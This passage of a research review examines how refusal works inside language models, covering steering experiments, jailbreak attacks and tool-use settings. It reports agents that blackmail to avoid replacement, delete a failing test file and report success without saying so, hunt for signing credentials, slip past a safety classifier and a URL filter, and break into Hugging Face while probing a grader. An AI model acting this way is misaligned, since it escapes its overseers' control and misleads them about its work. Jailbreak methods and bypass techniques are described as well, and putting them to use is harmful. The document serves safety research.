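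### Steering a model that can rewrite its reasoning

Written reasoning also makes refusal harder to control with a single direction. In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) tested DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B on 100 harmful requests that it normally refuses. They steered it away from refusal and varied what happened to its reasoning.

| Reasoning | Steering during the answer | Complied |
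|---|---|---|
| Original | No | 0% |
| Original | Yes | 39% |
| Removed | Yes | 70% |
| Rewritten under steering | Yes | 94% |
| Rewritten under steering | No | 48% |

The original reasoning seems to protect refusal, since steering worked much better when the researchers removed it, though some of the increase could come from the model behaving differently without reasoning. The last row is more relevant to self-jailbreaking because the rewritten reasoning alone, with steering off, still led to compliance in nearly half the cases. Text can therefore carry a change forward after the intervention on the activations has ended, and an excuse that a model writes for itself might do the same.

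Restoring the refusal signal during the answer may therefore not be enough to make a model refuse once it has finished reasoning towards compliance, even if a weak signal caused the failure. Yong and Bach steered immediately after the excuse, while the model could still change the rest of its reasoning. The results from *Beyond a Single Direction* come from one model and from requests it refuses, so they do not show how much reasoning towards compliance would limit the effect of steering towards refusal.

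### Repairs tested on both kinds of failure

Yong and Bach retrained s1.1-7B with 50 examples of reasoning about safety added to its original data. The examples contained plain harmful requests and no jailbreaks, but the training also made jailbreaks less successful.

| Test | Harmful answers before | Harmful answers after |
|---|---|---|
| Plain StrongREJECT requests | 80.2% | 4.9% |
| Requests in the past tense | 88.6% | 16.8% |
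| Prefill attack | 92.1% | 14.6% |
| WildJailbreak | 90.7% | 19.7% |

This is a shared repair, but a general shift towards refusal would also reduce all four rates, and the retrained model did have a lower compliance projection. About 37 percent of its safe answers still followed reasoning that contained self-jailbreaking, so such reasoning is not enough to produce a harmful answer when the model is less inclined to comply.

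Yang, Yu and colleagues tried a narrower repair by placing a single learned token at the start of the reasoning. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, this cut harmful answers to plain requests from 37 to 2 percent. Attack success rates fell less, from 62 to 25 percent for gibberish suffixes and from 51 to 23 percent for WildJailbreak. The researchers suggest that jailbreaks often act earlier, by changing whether the model recognises harm. Alternatively, the attacks may weaken the same refusal signal that ordinary reasoning weakens, but to a greater degree. Measuring the model's internal harmfulness signal at the end of the request in the remaining failures would help distinguish these explanations.

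## Harmful requests carried out through tools

An agent can act by itself through tool calls, whereas a chat model causes harm only if someone uses its words. The developer gives the model a schema for each tool that describes what it does and which arguments it takes. To use a tool, the model writes a structured command such as `query_clinical_data(dataset="patient_records")`. The surrounding software runs the command and adds the result to the model's input.

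A model writes a tool call token by token, as it writes a refusal, and may produce both in response to the same request. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) describes a model that called a function to request data it was not allowed to access, while replying that it had to follow data protection rules. In such cases the user asks for the harmful action, unlike in the break-ins during Anthropic's hacking tests.

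### Refusing in words while acting

Cartagena and Teixeira tested six models in simulated jobs in fields such as finance, law and education. When the system message encouraged tool use, 79.3 percent of GPT-5.2's text refusals came with a forbidden tool call, compared with 7.2 percent of Claude Sonnet 4.5's. When the message stressed safety, all six models still sometimes refused in text but made a forbidden call. This happened in 219 runs, about 5 percent of the total.

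Most of these scenarios use a jailbreak framing, such as telling the model to be an "evil confidant", so they provide little evidence about natural failures. Because the tool calls come before the final reply, a model might fetch data, identify it as sensitive and only then refuse to share it. This refusal may still prevent a leak, but it comes too late to prevent the access.

A model can also look safe because it rarely uses tools. With a neutral system message, Claude made no forbidden call in 80 percent of runs, compared with 21 to 33 percent for the other models. But it called no tool in 74 percent of runs. When it made at least one tool call, it avoided forbidden calls in only 24 percent of runs, compared with 11 to 15 percent for the other models.

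Two other studies found a similar gap without a jailbreak. *Before Retrieval Begins* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026) tested seven open models with plain harmful requests and a tool for fetching a web page. Models also refused in text in 33.6 percent of the turns in which they called the tool. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (Yu, Carroll and Bentley, 2026) tested Llama 3.1 70B with instructions not to transfer more than $1,000 at once or split a payment to get around the limit. Without tools, none of its replies broke the rule. With a transfer tool, it broke or tried to break the rule in 63 percent of ordinary cases and in 85 percent of cases where the user described the payment as, for example, an internal correction.

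Cartagena and Teixeira suggest that models produce text and tool calls through partly separate pathways, and that safety training mainly affects the text. They present this as a hypothesis, since they did not examine the models' internals.

### What changes when tools become visible

*Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* investigates when the gap appears and what changes internally. The researchers gave eight open models harmful tasks from AgentHarm, the agent benchmark used in the experiments on long inputs. They kept the wording of each task the same and changed the instructions around it to create five conditions:

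- **Chat:** the model has no tools and must answer in prose.
- **Agent description:** the system message describes the model as an autonomous assistant with tools, but the model does not receive any.
- **Tools visible:** the model receives schemas for the tools it would need and for seven general ones, such as sending email, but must still answer in prose.
- **Tools visible and encouraged:** the system message also tells the model to use a tool whenever one can do the job, though the closing instruction still asks for prose.
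- **Told to act:** the closing instruction tells the model to carry out the task with tool calls.

The agent description alone had little consistent effect, changing refusal rates by −2.4 to +8.2 percentage points. The table shows refusal rates in the other four conditions.

| Model | Chat | Tools visible | Visible and encouraged | Told to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94.1% | 55.1% | 39.5% | 9.6% |
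| Qwen3 32B | 96.8% | 81.1% | 73.0% | 29.5% |
| Qwen3 8B | 97.1% | 78.7% | 74.4% | 53.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 89.2% | 71.5% | 64.2% | 60.7% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 94.5% | 85.7% | 79.1% | 67.3% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 72.5% | 64.2% | 53.5% | 45.4% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 99.8% | 88.9% | 82.6% | 79.4% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 93.5% | 87.1% | 85.0% | 78.0% |

Refusal was 15.5 to 84.4 points lower when the model was instructed to act than in chat. Making the tools visible accounted for 23 to 62 percent of this drop, or 35 to 88 percent when the system message also encouraged their use. An instruction to write a tool call may suppress refusal in the same way as an instruction to answer with a single letter, but this cannot explain why refusal fell when the closing instruction still asked for prose.

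In one example, a user asked Qwen3 32B to book a hotel in Newcastle and tell clients where to meet for a drug handover. The model refused in chat, but when it had tools, it booked the hotel and emailed the clients.

The chat condition may exaggerate the gap, because a model without tools has another reason to decline a task that requires action. The researchers did not count a reply as a refusal if it cited only missing tools. Even by this count, the models refused 23 to 61 percent of harmless tasks in chat, so a high chat refusal rate does not always mean that the model recognised harm. The scoring also differed, because a judge model read the chat replies while a program checked for the relevant tool calls in the conditions with tools.

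These problems matter most for Llama 3.1 8B, whose refusal rate fell the most. In 65 percent of its chat replies to harmful requests, it refused without giving a reason. Its refusal rate with tools is also uncertain. In a separate comparison on a larger set of tasks, it refused 7.5 percent of the tasks when the researchers scored a single reply, but 31.6 percent when they let it work through each task over several turns. For the other seven models, the two rates differed by about 7 percentage points or less.

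A smaller experiment on privacy showed the same pattern. The system message told the models not to disclose private information about other people, and the user asked them to send some. The refusal rate fell from 99.6 to 0.4 percent in Llama 3.1 8B and from 86.4 to 0 percent in Qwen3 8B. The fall was small in the two Gemma models and not statistically significant in GPT-OSS 20B.

### Recognising harm without refusing

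When tools are present, the models' activations still contain information about whether a request is harmful, in a form that partly carries over between chat and tool prompts. The researchers computed one harm direction from chat prompts and another from tool prompts, using activations at the last token before the reply. They then measured how often a randomly chosen harmful request had a higher projection than a randomly chosen harmless one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. The chat direction scored 0.76 to 0.91 on tool prompts, and the tool direction scored 0.73 to 0.94 on chat prompts.

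The models' behaviour also suggests that they still respond to the harmfulness of a request. When Nawal and colleagues asked their models to summarise a web page, the models fetched it 95 to 100 percent of the time. When asked to use the same page for something harmful, they fetched it 8 to 90 percent of the time, depending on the model.

The representation of harm differs between the chat and tool settings. The cosine similarity between the chat and tool directions was 0.22 to 0.71, while directions computed from separate halves of the data within one setting had a similarity of at least 0.94. The researchers then looked for neurons in four late layers that contributed more to the harm projection in one setting than in the other. They ablated these neurons by setting their activations to the average for harmless requests.

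In all seven dense models, which use the same weights for every token, ablating 800 or more of a setting's own neurons affected its harm projection more than ablating the other setting's neurons did. The pattern was inconsistent for attention heads and unreliable in GPT-OSS, which sends each token through a selection of specialised subnetworks.

This is causal evidence that partly different neurons carry the harm signal in the two settings. The researchers measured how ablation changed the harm projection, not the models' replies, so it does not show that refusal depends on different neurons. These are also late layers, so some of the neurons may differ only because a refusal in prose starts differently from a tool call.

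The researchers next compared refusal rates for requests with similar harm projections. With tools, the models answered requests with lower projections and refused those with higher ones, and the change was fairly sharp. In chat, they refused across most of the range. Among the third of requests with the lowest harm projections, refusal rates were 43 to 98 percentage points higher in chat than with tools. Every model had a higher refusal threshold with tools. In five of the eight models, the chat threshold was below the projections of all the harmful requests, so only an upper bound on it is known.

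This is a real counterpart to the raised threshold in the toy example. The projections fell for most requests when tools were present, but projections onto random directions fell about as much, so there is no sign that tools specifically weaken the harm signal.

The evidence for a higher threshold has two weaknesses. The harm directions in the two settings differ, so equal projections may not mean that the model represents the requests as equally harmful. The harm direction also overlaps heavily with the refusal direction at this token, so the projection partly measures refusal and would predict it whatever the model represents about harm.

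Even so, these failures look more like blocked refusal than masked harm. They resemble DAN and the roleplay jailbreaks more than CodeAttack.

The resemblance to roleplay may not be exact, because more of the difference between harmful and harmless requests may reach the end of the prompt with tools. When roleplay removed refusal, Chowdhury and colleagues' score for how much of this difference remains was only 0.09 to 0.14 at the start of the reply. If the difference is equally large in chat and with tools, the corresponding score here is the cosine similarity between the two harm directions, 0.22 to 0.71. However, the studies used different models and layers.

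Evidence also suggests that text refusals and tool calls share some internal mechanisms. Nawal and colleagues computed a refusal direction without tools, then steered along it at the token that determines whether the model calls one. Compared with steering along a random direction, this reduced harmful calls by 71 points in Mistral Nemo 12B, 33 points in Hermes 3 8B and 6 points in Llama 3.1 8B, but increased them by 12 points in Qwen 2.5 7B. The other three models showed no clear effect, but the random direction or the model's low calling rate left little room for one.

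Nawal and colleagues also trained the models on 80 harmful requests answered with text refusals and 80 harmless examples, none of which included tool calls. Harmful calls fell by 20 to 62 points in the three models that still used the tool for at least 95 percent of harmless requests. In the other four, the training damaged ordinary tool use, so the results are hard to interpret. The evidence is preliminary because each model was trained only once, but it counts against completely separate pathways for refusing in text and withholding harmful tool calls.

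### Whether attacks in chat predict failures with tools

If jailbreaks and tools use up the same margin, a model should be easier to attack in the setting where it already refuses less. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* tests this with the search method used to find many gibberish suffixes. The search starts from 24 tokens of filler text. Each step tries 96 single-token changes and keeps the one that makes a chosen target output most likely. For each of the seven dense models, the researchers selected 8 to 12 harmful requests that the model refused both in chat and with tools, then ran 40 steps in each setting.

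| Model | Refusals broken in chat | Refusals broken with tools | Fall in refusal without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 83% | 84.4 points |
| Qwen3 32B | 8% | 92% | 67.3 points |
| Qwen3 8B | 25% | 92% | 43.4 points |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0% | 100% | 28.4 points |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0% | 25% | 27.3 points |
| Ministral 3 8B | 92% | 100% | 27.1 points |
| Gemma 4 12B | 0% | 20% | 15.5 points |

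The prediction holds within each model, since refusal is weaker with tools than in chat both before and during the attack. In Llama 3.1 70B, the attack usually needed only about two steps to break a refusal with tools, but it broke none in chat. When a refusal direction was gradually ablated, refusal with tools also broke down first wherever both kinds of refusal broke down before the model lost the ability to do harmless tasks.

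However, the attack had a different target in each setting. In chat, the target was a reply beginning with "Sure, here is". With tools, it was the tool call that the prompt had already told the model to make, which may be easier to produce. Some of the difference could come from the targets rather than from a smaller margin.

Across models, robustness in chat barely predicts how much refusal falls when tools are added. The search never broke Llama 3.1 8B in chat, yet its refusal rate fell from 94 to 10 percent when it had tools, even without an attack. Ministral 3 8B was by far the easiest to break in chat but had one of the smallest falls. The rank correlation between the first and last columns is about −0.02, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship.

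Ministral's fall may be small partly because it already refused less in chat. Across the seven models, the rank correlation between attack success in chat and the share of requests not refused when told to act is about 0.37. This is in the expected direction, but with so few models it could easily be due to chance.

The search was also too short to rank the models well, since it broke no refusals in chat for four of the seven. A longer attack might separate them. The samples are also small. The search broke none of 12 refusals in Llama 3.1 8B, which is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 22 percent. The data cannot rule out a useful relationship between attacks in chat and failures with tools, but they provide no good evidence of one.

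A shared margin could also exist without chat attacks predicting how often models refuse harmful requests when they have tools. Chat attacks measure the margin a model starts with, but tools may raise the threshold, and so reduce that margin, by different amounts in different models. In the toy example, suppose tools raise the threshold from 5 to 9 in Model A and from 5 to 15 in Model B. Model A then refuses 69 percent of harmful requests and Model B only 31 percent, even though Model B resists the jailbreak in chat much better.

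Attacks on a model that already has tools may be more informative. With tools available, the two Gemma models were the hardest to break and also refused most often when there was no attack. Similarly, *Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026), the patching and steering study, found that five models ranked in the same order by unsafe tool calls under ordinary and jailbreak-style prompts.

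### Unsafe actions with and without a jailbreak

*Jailbreak Context Lingers* (Wang, Jian and colleagues, 2026) allows a closer comparison because it tests agents on the same tasks with and without a jailbreak. Each of its 192 simulated office tasks combines legitimate work with an extra request that the rules forbid. For example, an aviation records clerk has to compile a report on aircraft defects, and the user also asks the clerk to mark a faulty cargo door as deferred before an engineer has signed for it. The jailbreak is text added to the user's message. The comparison condition replaces it with harmless text of similar length.

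Before its next action, the agent received either a neutral reminder to review the remaining work or a safety reminder to check for harm and missing permissions. The safety reminder sometimes led an agent to finish legitimate work that it had not finished after the neutral one. In other cases, the agent took the forbidden action whichever reminder it received. The table shows how often this happened with and without the jailbreak text.

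| Model | With jailbreak text | With harmless text instead |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 82% | 90% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 23% | 35% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 17% | 6% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 14% | 18% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 13% | 2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3% | 3% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 2% | 4% |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 1% | 1% |

The jailbreak text made these failures clearly more common only in Gemma 3 12B and Mistral Small 24B. In most of the other models, they were slightly more common without it, so the extra request was often enough to cause them by itself. The two columns have a rank correlation of about 0.88, but this is limited evidence that failures under attack predict natural ones, because the jailbreak had so little effect in most models that both columns measure nearly the same thing.

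Wang and colleagues also tested whether an internal measurement could predict the outcome on unseen tasks. Using activation patching near the last layer, they replaced the activation after the neutral reminder with the one after the safety reminder and measured how much the next-token scores changed. For the repeated forbidden actions, they used the difference between the effect with the jailbreak text and the effect with the harmless text. They then trained a simple classifier on all but one of a model's tasks and used it to predict the outcome on the remaining one.

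On the same scale, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation, the best result for repeated forbidden actions was 0.702, in Gemma 3 12B. The best result was 0.675 for cases where the safety reminder led the agent to finish the legitimate work, and 0.777 for cases where the reminder stopped the agent from completing a harmless task. Most results were much weaker, and only 9 of the 23 that Wang and colleagues could estimate had a 95 percent confidence interval entirely above chance.

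These predictions carry over between tasks within one model, but they do not test whether jailbreaks predict natural failures. The training and test runs for the classifier of repeated forbidden actions all contained jailbreak text. Applying the classifier to the runs with harmless text would be a closer test, but it would need a different measurement, because the current one requires a jailbroken version of every task.

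## Harmful actions that nobody requested

In those office tasks, the user asked for the forbidden action. In other cases, the user sets a harmless task and the model adds the harm itself, for example by blackmailing a manager or deleting someone else's files. A simple argument suggests that refusal mechanisms cannot explain such failures:

1. Researchers compute the refusal direction by comparing harmful requests with harmless ones, so it measures how a model responds to a request.
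2. When a model starts a harmful action itself, it has received no harmful request.
3. A jailbreak suppresses the refusal that a harmful request would otherwise cause. Without such a request, there is no refusal to suppress.

If this is right, a low refusal signal in both a jailbreak and a harmful action that nobody requested would not be evidence that they share a mechanism, because the signal is also low in every harmless task.

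### Whether the requests are harmless

The second premise fits blackmail well. In 2025, Anthropic tested 16 models from several developers in simulated companies, where they could send emails and read sensitive information. According to the highlights in beSpacific's *Agentic Misalignment*, the models had only harmless business goals, but models from every developer sometimes acted against the company when this was the only way to avoid replacement or reach their goals. Fortune (2025) reports that leading models normally refuse harmful requests, so a general loss of refusal is an unlikely explanation.

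But the prompts contain troubling material. In one scenario, the model reads emails showing that the company is about to replace it and that the executive in charge is having an affair. A harmfulness direction might respond to this material even though nobody has asked for anything harmful.

The premise also holds for much of the destructive behaviour that Anthropic describes in its 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview. When employees used early versions of the model as a coding agent, its destructive actions included deleting files without being asked and changing a live database in response to a diagnostic question. In some sessions, the model also broke an explicit limit that the user had set. Those failures include disobeying an instruction, which a direction computed from requests about weapons or fraud may not detect.

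Cheating can also begin with a harmless request. Anthropic told Mythos Preview to make five failing tests pass without modifying any test files. The model's fix broke another test, so the model deleted that test's file, reasoning that deleting a file is different from modifying it. It then reported success without mentioning the deletion. The request is less clearly harmless when a model cheats in a hacking test, because such tests require break-ins from the start.

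### Whether there is any refusal to suppress

The third premise covers only the user's request, but a model also processes everything it has written since. In some single-prompt jailbreaks, a harm signal returned while the model was writing its reply. A model might likewise register harm in its own planned words and actions but fail to stop. That would resemble blocked refusal, even though the original request was harmless.

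One of Anthropic's experiments shows that a model can refuse partway through such a task. A user asked Mythos Preview to fix a bug and submit a signed code change, but the model lacked the signing credentials. When the user objected that it had done this before, the model searched the system for credentials and eventually tried to extract them from another program's memory.

Anthropic replayed this session while steering along a sparse autoencoder feature that responds to unsafe and risky code. Subtracting the feature made the model work by ordinary means without considering the search. Adding a moderate amount also made the search less common, because the model often stopped, described the task as unsafe and refused.

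This is causal evidence that a model can refuse to continue because of its own actions rather than the user's request. However, the steering may have created the refusal, so the result does not show that the original run contained a blocked refusal signal.

Anthropic suggests that the feature, when strong enough, activates a "guilt/refusal circuit". The ten emotion vectors most similar to the feature all represent intense negative emotions, which fits this interpretation, but the highest cosine similarity was only 0.13. The experiment did not trace the circuit or measure the refusal direction.

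In some other settings, moderate steering along such features made the harmful action more common, and only stronger steering led to refusal. Anthropic's explanation is that a weak signal activates the concept of the action, while a strong one also activates its negative associations. If so, a small rise in a harm-related signal could make a model less safe, unlike in the earlier toy examples, where more perceived harm always made refusal more likely.

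### Signs that a model registers the violation

The evidence that models represent their own violations internally is mostly correlational. In one of Anthropic's transcripts, the model had been told not to read the database records that contained the answer to its task. It accidentally wrote too broad a search, which returned the answer anyway. No concerning features were active when the model wrote the search, but features related to cheating and privileged information became strongly active once the answer appeared. The model then submitted the leaked number and widened its confidence interval to avoid suspicion.

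The timing suggests that the features distinguish an accidental leak from its deliberate use, but the model was writing about the leak by then, so the features may have responded to the topic of that text. Similarly, a feature for risky code should be active when an agent reads another program's memory, whether or not the agent has permission. Anthropic found no clear evidence that the model represented the credential search as explicitly wrong.

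A model may also register that an action breaks a rule without registering that it is wrong. In another session, a safety classifier stopped Mythos Preview from putting a dangerous permission setting into a script. The model agreed with the block, then planned to have the user add the setting when running the script. Features related to evasion and policy violations were active, but the output of an activation verbalizer, a model trained to describe activations in words, indicated that Mythos Preview treated its workaround as legitimate.

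Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes a similar case. Mythos 5 was not allowed direct internet access, and a filter had rejected its first attempt to fetch a web address. It wrote that it would check whether the network was reachable, and then it split the address into pieces that would get past the filter. A verbalizer described this as a trick to bypass the filter. Anthropic warns that verbalizer descriptions can be hallucinated. This one could also have come from the command itself, where the trick is visible.

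A signal can predict a behaviour accurately without influencing it. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) reports a classifier direction that explained 79.5 percent of the variation in a behaviour but had no causal effect on it. Features that activate during a harmful action are therefore only weak evidence for the reply to the original argument, unless changing them also changes the action.

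One causal result favours the original argument. Anthropic weakened Mythos Preview's internal representations of being tested and ran a broad set of simulated conversations. Cooperation with human misuse increased most, while the effects on deception, power-seeking and self-preservation were limited. This would be expected if user-requested and model-initiated harm depend on partly different mechanisms. Another explanation is that openly harmful requests look more like tests, so weakening these representations changes the model's responses to them more.

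### Emotion-like states

If suppressed refusal does not explain self-initiated harm, something else must make the harmful action attractive. The best causal evidence concerns internal representations of emotions. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters experiencing 171 different emotions, then used the model's activations on these stories to compute a vector for each emotion. These vectors can influence behaviour whether or not the model feels anything.

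An early, unreleased version of Sonnet 4.5 chose blackmail in 22 percent of runs on a set of blackmail scenarios. Steering with the "desperate" vector raised this rate, and the "calm" vector lowered it. Moderate steering with "anger" also increased blackmail, but at high strength the model told the whole company about the affair it could have used for blackmail, which destroyed its leverage. Weakening the "nervous" vector also made blackmail more common.

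The company Dejan AI found much smaller effects in its own version of the scenario. The blackmail rate was 86 percent without steering, 82 percent with "calm" added, 91 percent with "calm" subtracted and 89 percent with "desperate" added. These differences are in the expected direction, but with 100 runs per condition they could easily be due to chance. The high starting rate left little room for an increase, but it doesn't explain why adding "calm" reduced the rate so little. Steering strengths are hard to compare across models, so this is a weak replication rather than a refutation.

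Emotion vectors had similar effects on cheating. Anthropic gave Sonnet 4.5 coding tasks with requirements that no honest solution could meet. In one example, the "desperate" vector became more active after each failed attempt, peaked when the model considered a solution that would work only on the tests, and fell once the tests passed. Steering with the "desperate" vector caused more cheating, and steering with "calm" caused less. In some cases, the model cheated more under "desperate" steering while its written reasoning stayed composed, so a reader could not have identified the cause from the text.

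The effects were reversed for destructive actions in Mythos Preview. Anthropic took real coding transcripts, cut them off just before a destructive action, and generated new continuations. Steering with vectors for "peaceful" or "relaxed" made the model deliberate less and act destructively more often. Steering with vectors for negative emotions, such as frustration and paranoia, or for traits such as caution and perfectionism, made it deliberate more and act destructively less often. Even without steering, positive emotion vectors were more active before destructive actions than before the model paused to think.

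Anthropic suggests that positive emotions push the model to act immediately, whereas negative ones make it stop and consider the risks. This could also explain why reducing nervousness increased blackmail, but it does not easily explain why calm reduced it. The experiments used different models and vectors, so the results may conflict less than they appear to. Still, they do not support the idea that a single emotional state is behind all self-initiated harm, and making a model calmer could prevent one kind while encouraging another.

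These results do not settle whether refusal is involved. Desperation might make blackmail more attractive, or it might weaken whatever normally stops the model. To find out, researchers would need to measure the refusal signal while steering the emotion.

### Acting for the grader

During reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores a model's outputs. The model may also cheat because it has learned to pursue whatever it believes the grader rewards, even when its developers want something else. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this reward-seeking and tests for it by changing the model's beliefs.

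They wrote thousands of synthetic documents, such as news articles and internal memos, in which the grader prefers one behaviour and another authority prefers its opposite. They trained one copy of a model on these documents and another on documents with the preferences reversed. Let p be the share of outputs showing a behaviour when the documents describe it as the grader's preference, and q the share when they describe it as the other authority's. The researchers' measure is the difference between the logarithms of the odds:

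$$\Delta = \log\frac{p}{1-p} - \log\frac{q}{1-q}$$

A positive result means that the model follows the grader's preference over the user's. Reversing both preferences matters because a model that learned only what the grader prefers might predict that users prefer it too.

In one test, the model has to break an explicit promise of honesty to complete a coding task. Højmark and colleagues used an earlier and a later version of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that did not include safety training.

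| Version of o3 | Grader rewards completing the task, leadership prefers honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership prefers completing the task |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier | Breaks promise in 40% of runs | Breaks promise in 24% |
| Later | Breaks promise in 87% of runs | Breaks promise in 9% |

By the formula above, the gap is about 0.7 for the earlier version and 4.2 for the later one. The later version broke its promise about as often without the documents as it did after learning that the grader rewards task completion. Its behavior changed more when it learned that the grader rewards honesty.

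Two further results support the link to reward. Across 14 coding tests, o3 generally sided with the grader more often as training progressed. Its preferences between the other authorities changed comparatively little, so it had not simply become more responsive to any document. Training GPT-OSS 120B to cheat on tests raised its average shift towards the grader's preferences from 33 to 86 percentage points.

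This is causal evidence about beliefs and behaviour, but not about activations. The later o3 version sometimes acknowledged the conflict in its reasoning before breaking the promise, which fits the idea that a model can recognise a conflict and act anyway. Neither version had received safety training, so the experiment cannot show whether reward-seeking overcomes trained refusal.

The internal evidence is more limited. In another version of Mythos 5, Anthropic found signs that the model represented its grader in some coding tasks, usually without mentioning it. Weakening these representations lowered the model's reward and made it less likely to advertise its good conduct or declare that it was following instructions. These were mainly changes in presentation, and Anthropic did not test whether strengthening the representations would increase cheating. It also found little sign of grader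 awareness when employees used the model for ordinary work, so grader awareness may explain failures in training and tests better than failures elsewhere.

Changes during training also make it unlikely that weak refusal explains every harmful action that nobody requested. Anthropic took transcripts in which Mythos Preview had behaved in misaligned ways and generated new continuations with both the final model and its base model. Cheating and overeager behaviour were more common in the final model, but destructive actions and deception were somewhat less common. Training that made refusal uniformly weaker or stronger would not easily produce this mixture. The comparison probably exaggerates the increases, because the transcripts were chosen from the final model's own failures.

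A desire to satisfy or understand a grader may also have contributed to a real attack. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test called ExploitGym broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the test's grader worked. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, says that the agents found a universal cheat within four hours, then spent days trying to make the grader accept cheats.

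This resembles reward-seeking, but the evidence comes from what the agents did and wrote. Some of it is unreliable, since noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* notes that 7 percent of the transcripts examined were spoofed. No published study seems to examine these agents' activations, or activations during the break-ins in Anthropic's own hacking tests, so it is unknown whether the agents in either case registered harm or had any refusal signal.

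### A measurement that could decide between the accounts

A model that registers harm may fail to stop for two different reasons. Let h be how strongly it registers harm in its planned action, k how much of that signal becomes restraint, and g the pull towards completing the task. In a simple model, it takes the harmful action when

$$g > k\,h$$

| Situation | Perceived harm h | Restraint kh | Pull g | Acts? |
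|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model stops itself | 4 | 4 | 3 | No |
| Model does not register the harm | 1 | 1 | 3 | Yes |
| Something blocks restraint | 4 | 2 | 3 | Yes |
| The task outweighs restraint | 4 | 4 | 5 | Yes |

The failure resembles CodeAttack when the model does not detect the harm, and DAN when something blocks its restraint. When the drive to complete the task outweighs restraint, the failure is closer to the higher refusal threshold found with tools, because the model needs more restraint than usual to stop. Anthropic speculated that in the credential search, the drive to achieve the user's goal outweighed the model's assessment of the risk, which fits this last case.

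Researchers could distinguish these explanations by measuring the harmfulness direction on the words in which the model plans the action, and the refusal direction at the last token before the tool call. If the original argument is right, the refusal signal should stay at the level of an ordinary harmless task whether the model goes ahead or stops. If something blocks restraint, harmfulness should be high whether the model goes ahead or stops, but refusal should be higher when it stops. If the task outweighs restraint, both signals should be similar whether the model goes ahead or stops, but a motive such as desperation or reward-seeking should be stronger when it goes ahead.

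No published study seems to have measured both directions during blackmail, destructive actions or cheating. Researchers could adapt Anthropic's method of cutting a transcript before the harmful action. All continuations from one cut share the same earlier text, so their activations up to that point are identical and cannot explain why only some continuations cause harm. Researchers would therefore need many different cuts. For each cut, they would measure both directions once and record the rate of harmful continuations, then check whether the measurements predict the rate across cuts.

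Researchers would also need to check that the harmfulness direction responds to the violation and not just the topic. The same command to delete a directory is harmless if the user has allowed it and harmful if the user has forbidden it. A direction computed from ordinary harmful requests might respond in both cases or in neither. Comparing transcripts that differ only in whether the user gave permission would show whether the model represents that the action is unauthorised.

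## Restoring the refusal signal as a causal test

A repair test restores a weakened internal signal to see whether the safe behaviour returns. Many natural failures occur when the refusal signal is low, but the low signal may accompany the failure without causing it. If the low signal is the cause, restoring it should make the model refuse, or make an agent stop before the harmful action. If the harmful behaviour continues, either something else is causing it or the repair did not restore the intended signal.

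### Why a successful repair proves little

Enough steering makes a model refuse nearly anything. In *AlphaSteer*, Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested three open models against seven jailbreaks, including a persona, a gibberish suffix and requests written in cipher. Their baseline added a refusal direction to the activations on every prompt. This blocked every attack in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, and 99 percent of attacks in Gemma 2 9B. But Llama then answered only 4 percent of XSTest's harmless questions, down from 92 percent, and Qwen's score on school mathematics problems fell from 96 to 1 percent. A repair this strong would fix almost any failure to refuse, so it can't show whether two failures have the same cause.

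For a fair test, the repair should restore only as much of the refusal signal as the failure removed. Kabir and Tiganj's formula does this when λ = 1. The steering that made a reasoning model refuse after it had generated an excuse to comply came close in one case, where the steering strength was based on the measured drop in perceived harm.

Any disturbance might interrupt a jailbreak, even at a natural strength, so researchers also need to test random directions of the same length. Kwon did this for the prefill attack in Qwen 2.5 1.5B. Adding the harm direction at the forced opening words and the tokens after them restored refusal on 48 percent of harmful requests. Random directions restored refusal on 14 percent on average, but the 24 directions ranged from 0 to 60 percent, so a single random control could have made the harm direction look either very effective or useless.

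The repair should not make the model refuse harmless requests, but whether it does can depend on which tokens researchers apply it to. When Kwon added the same direction at every token, including those in the user's request, refusal of harmful requests rose to 58 percent, but the model also refused 40 percent of harmless ones. Adding the direction only at the reply's tokens kept refusal of harmless requests at 12 percent. According to Kwon, steering at the request makes a harmless request look harmful to the rest of the model.

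A broader repair worked better. Kwon averaged activations over the early part of the reply, subtracted the average under attack from the average without it, and added the difference to the activations on new prompts. This restored refusal on 74 percent of harmful requests, compared with 0 percent for a random vector, and raised refusal of harmless requests only from 12 to 18 percent.

Researchers also have to read the output. A model that produces gibberish makes no harmful tool calls, so it would look safer if they only counted those calls. Finally, they need evidence that the direction controls refusal in the model they are testing. Ablating it should make the model refuse fewer harmful requests, and adding it should make the model refuse more harmless ones. Without that evidence, a repair may have failed only because they restored the wrong direction.

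A repair can pass all these checks without undoing any damage to refusal. Kwon also stopped the early reply tokens from attending to the opening words forced by the prefill attack. This raised refusal of harmful requests from 3 to 24 percent, while removing the same amount of attention to other tokens had no such effect. But the same intervention also lowered the share of harmful continuations from 64 to 25 percent in the base model, which has no safety training and so no refusal to restore. The prefill attack therefore seems to work mainly through a language model's general tendency to continue the text it has, and the chat model refuses when that tendency weakens. If the same intervention also repaired a natural failure, the two failures might share only this tendency.

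### Restoring refusal before a tool call

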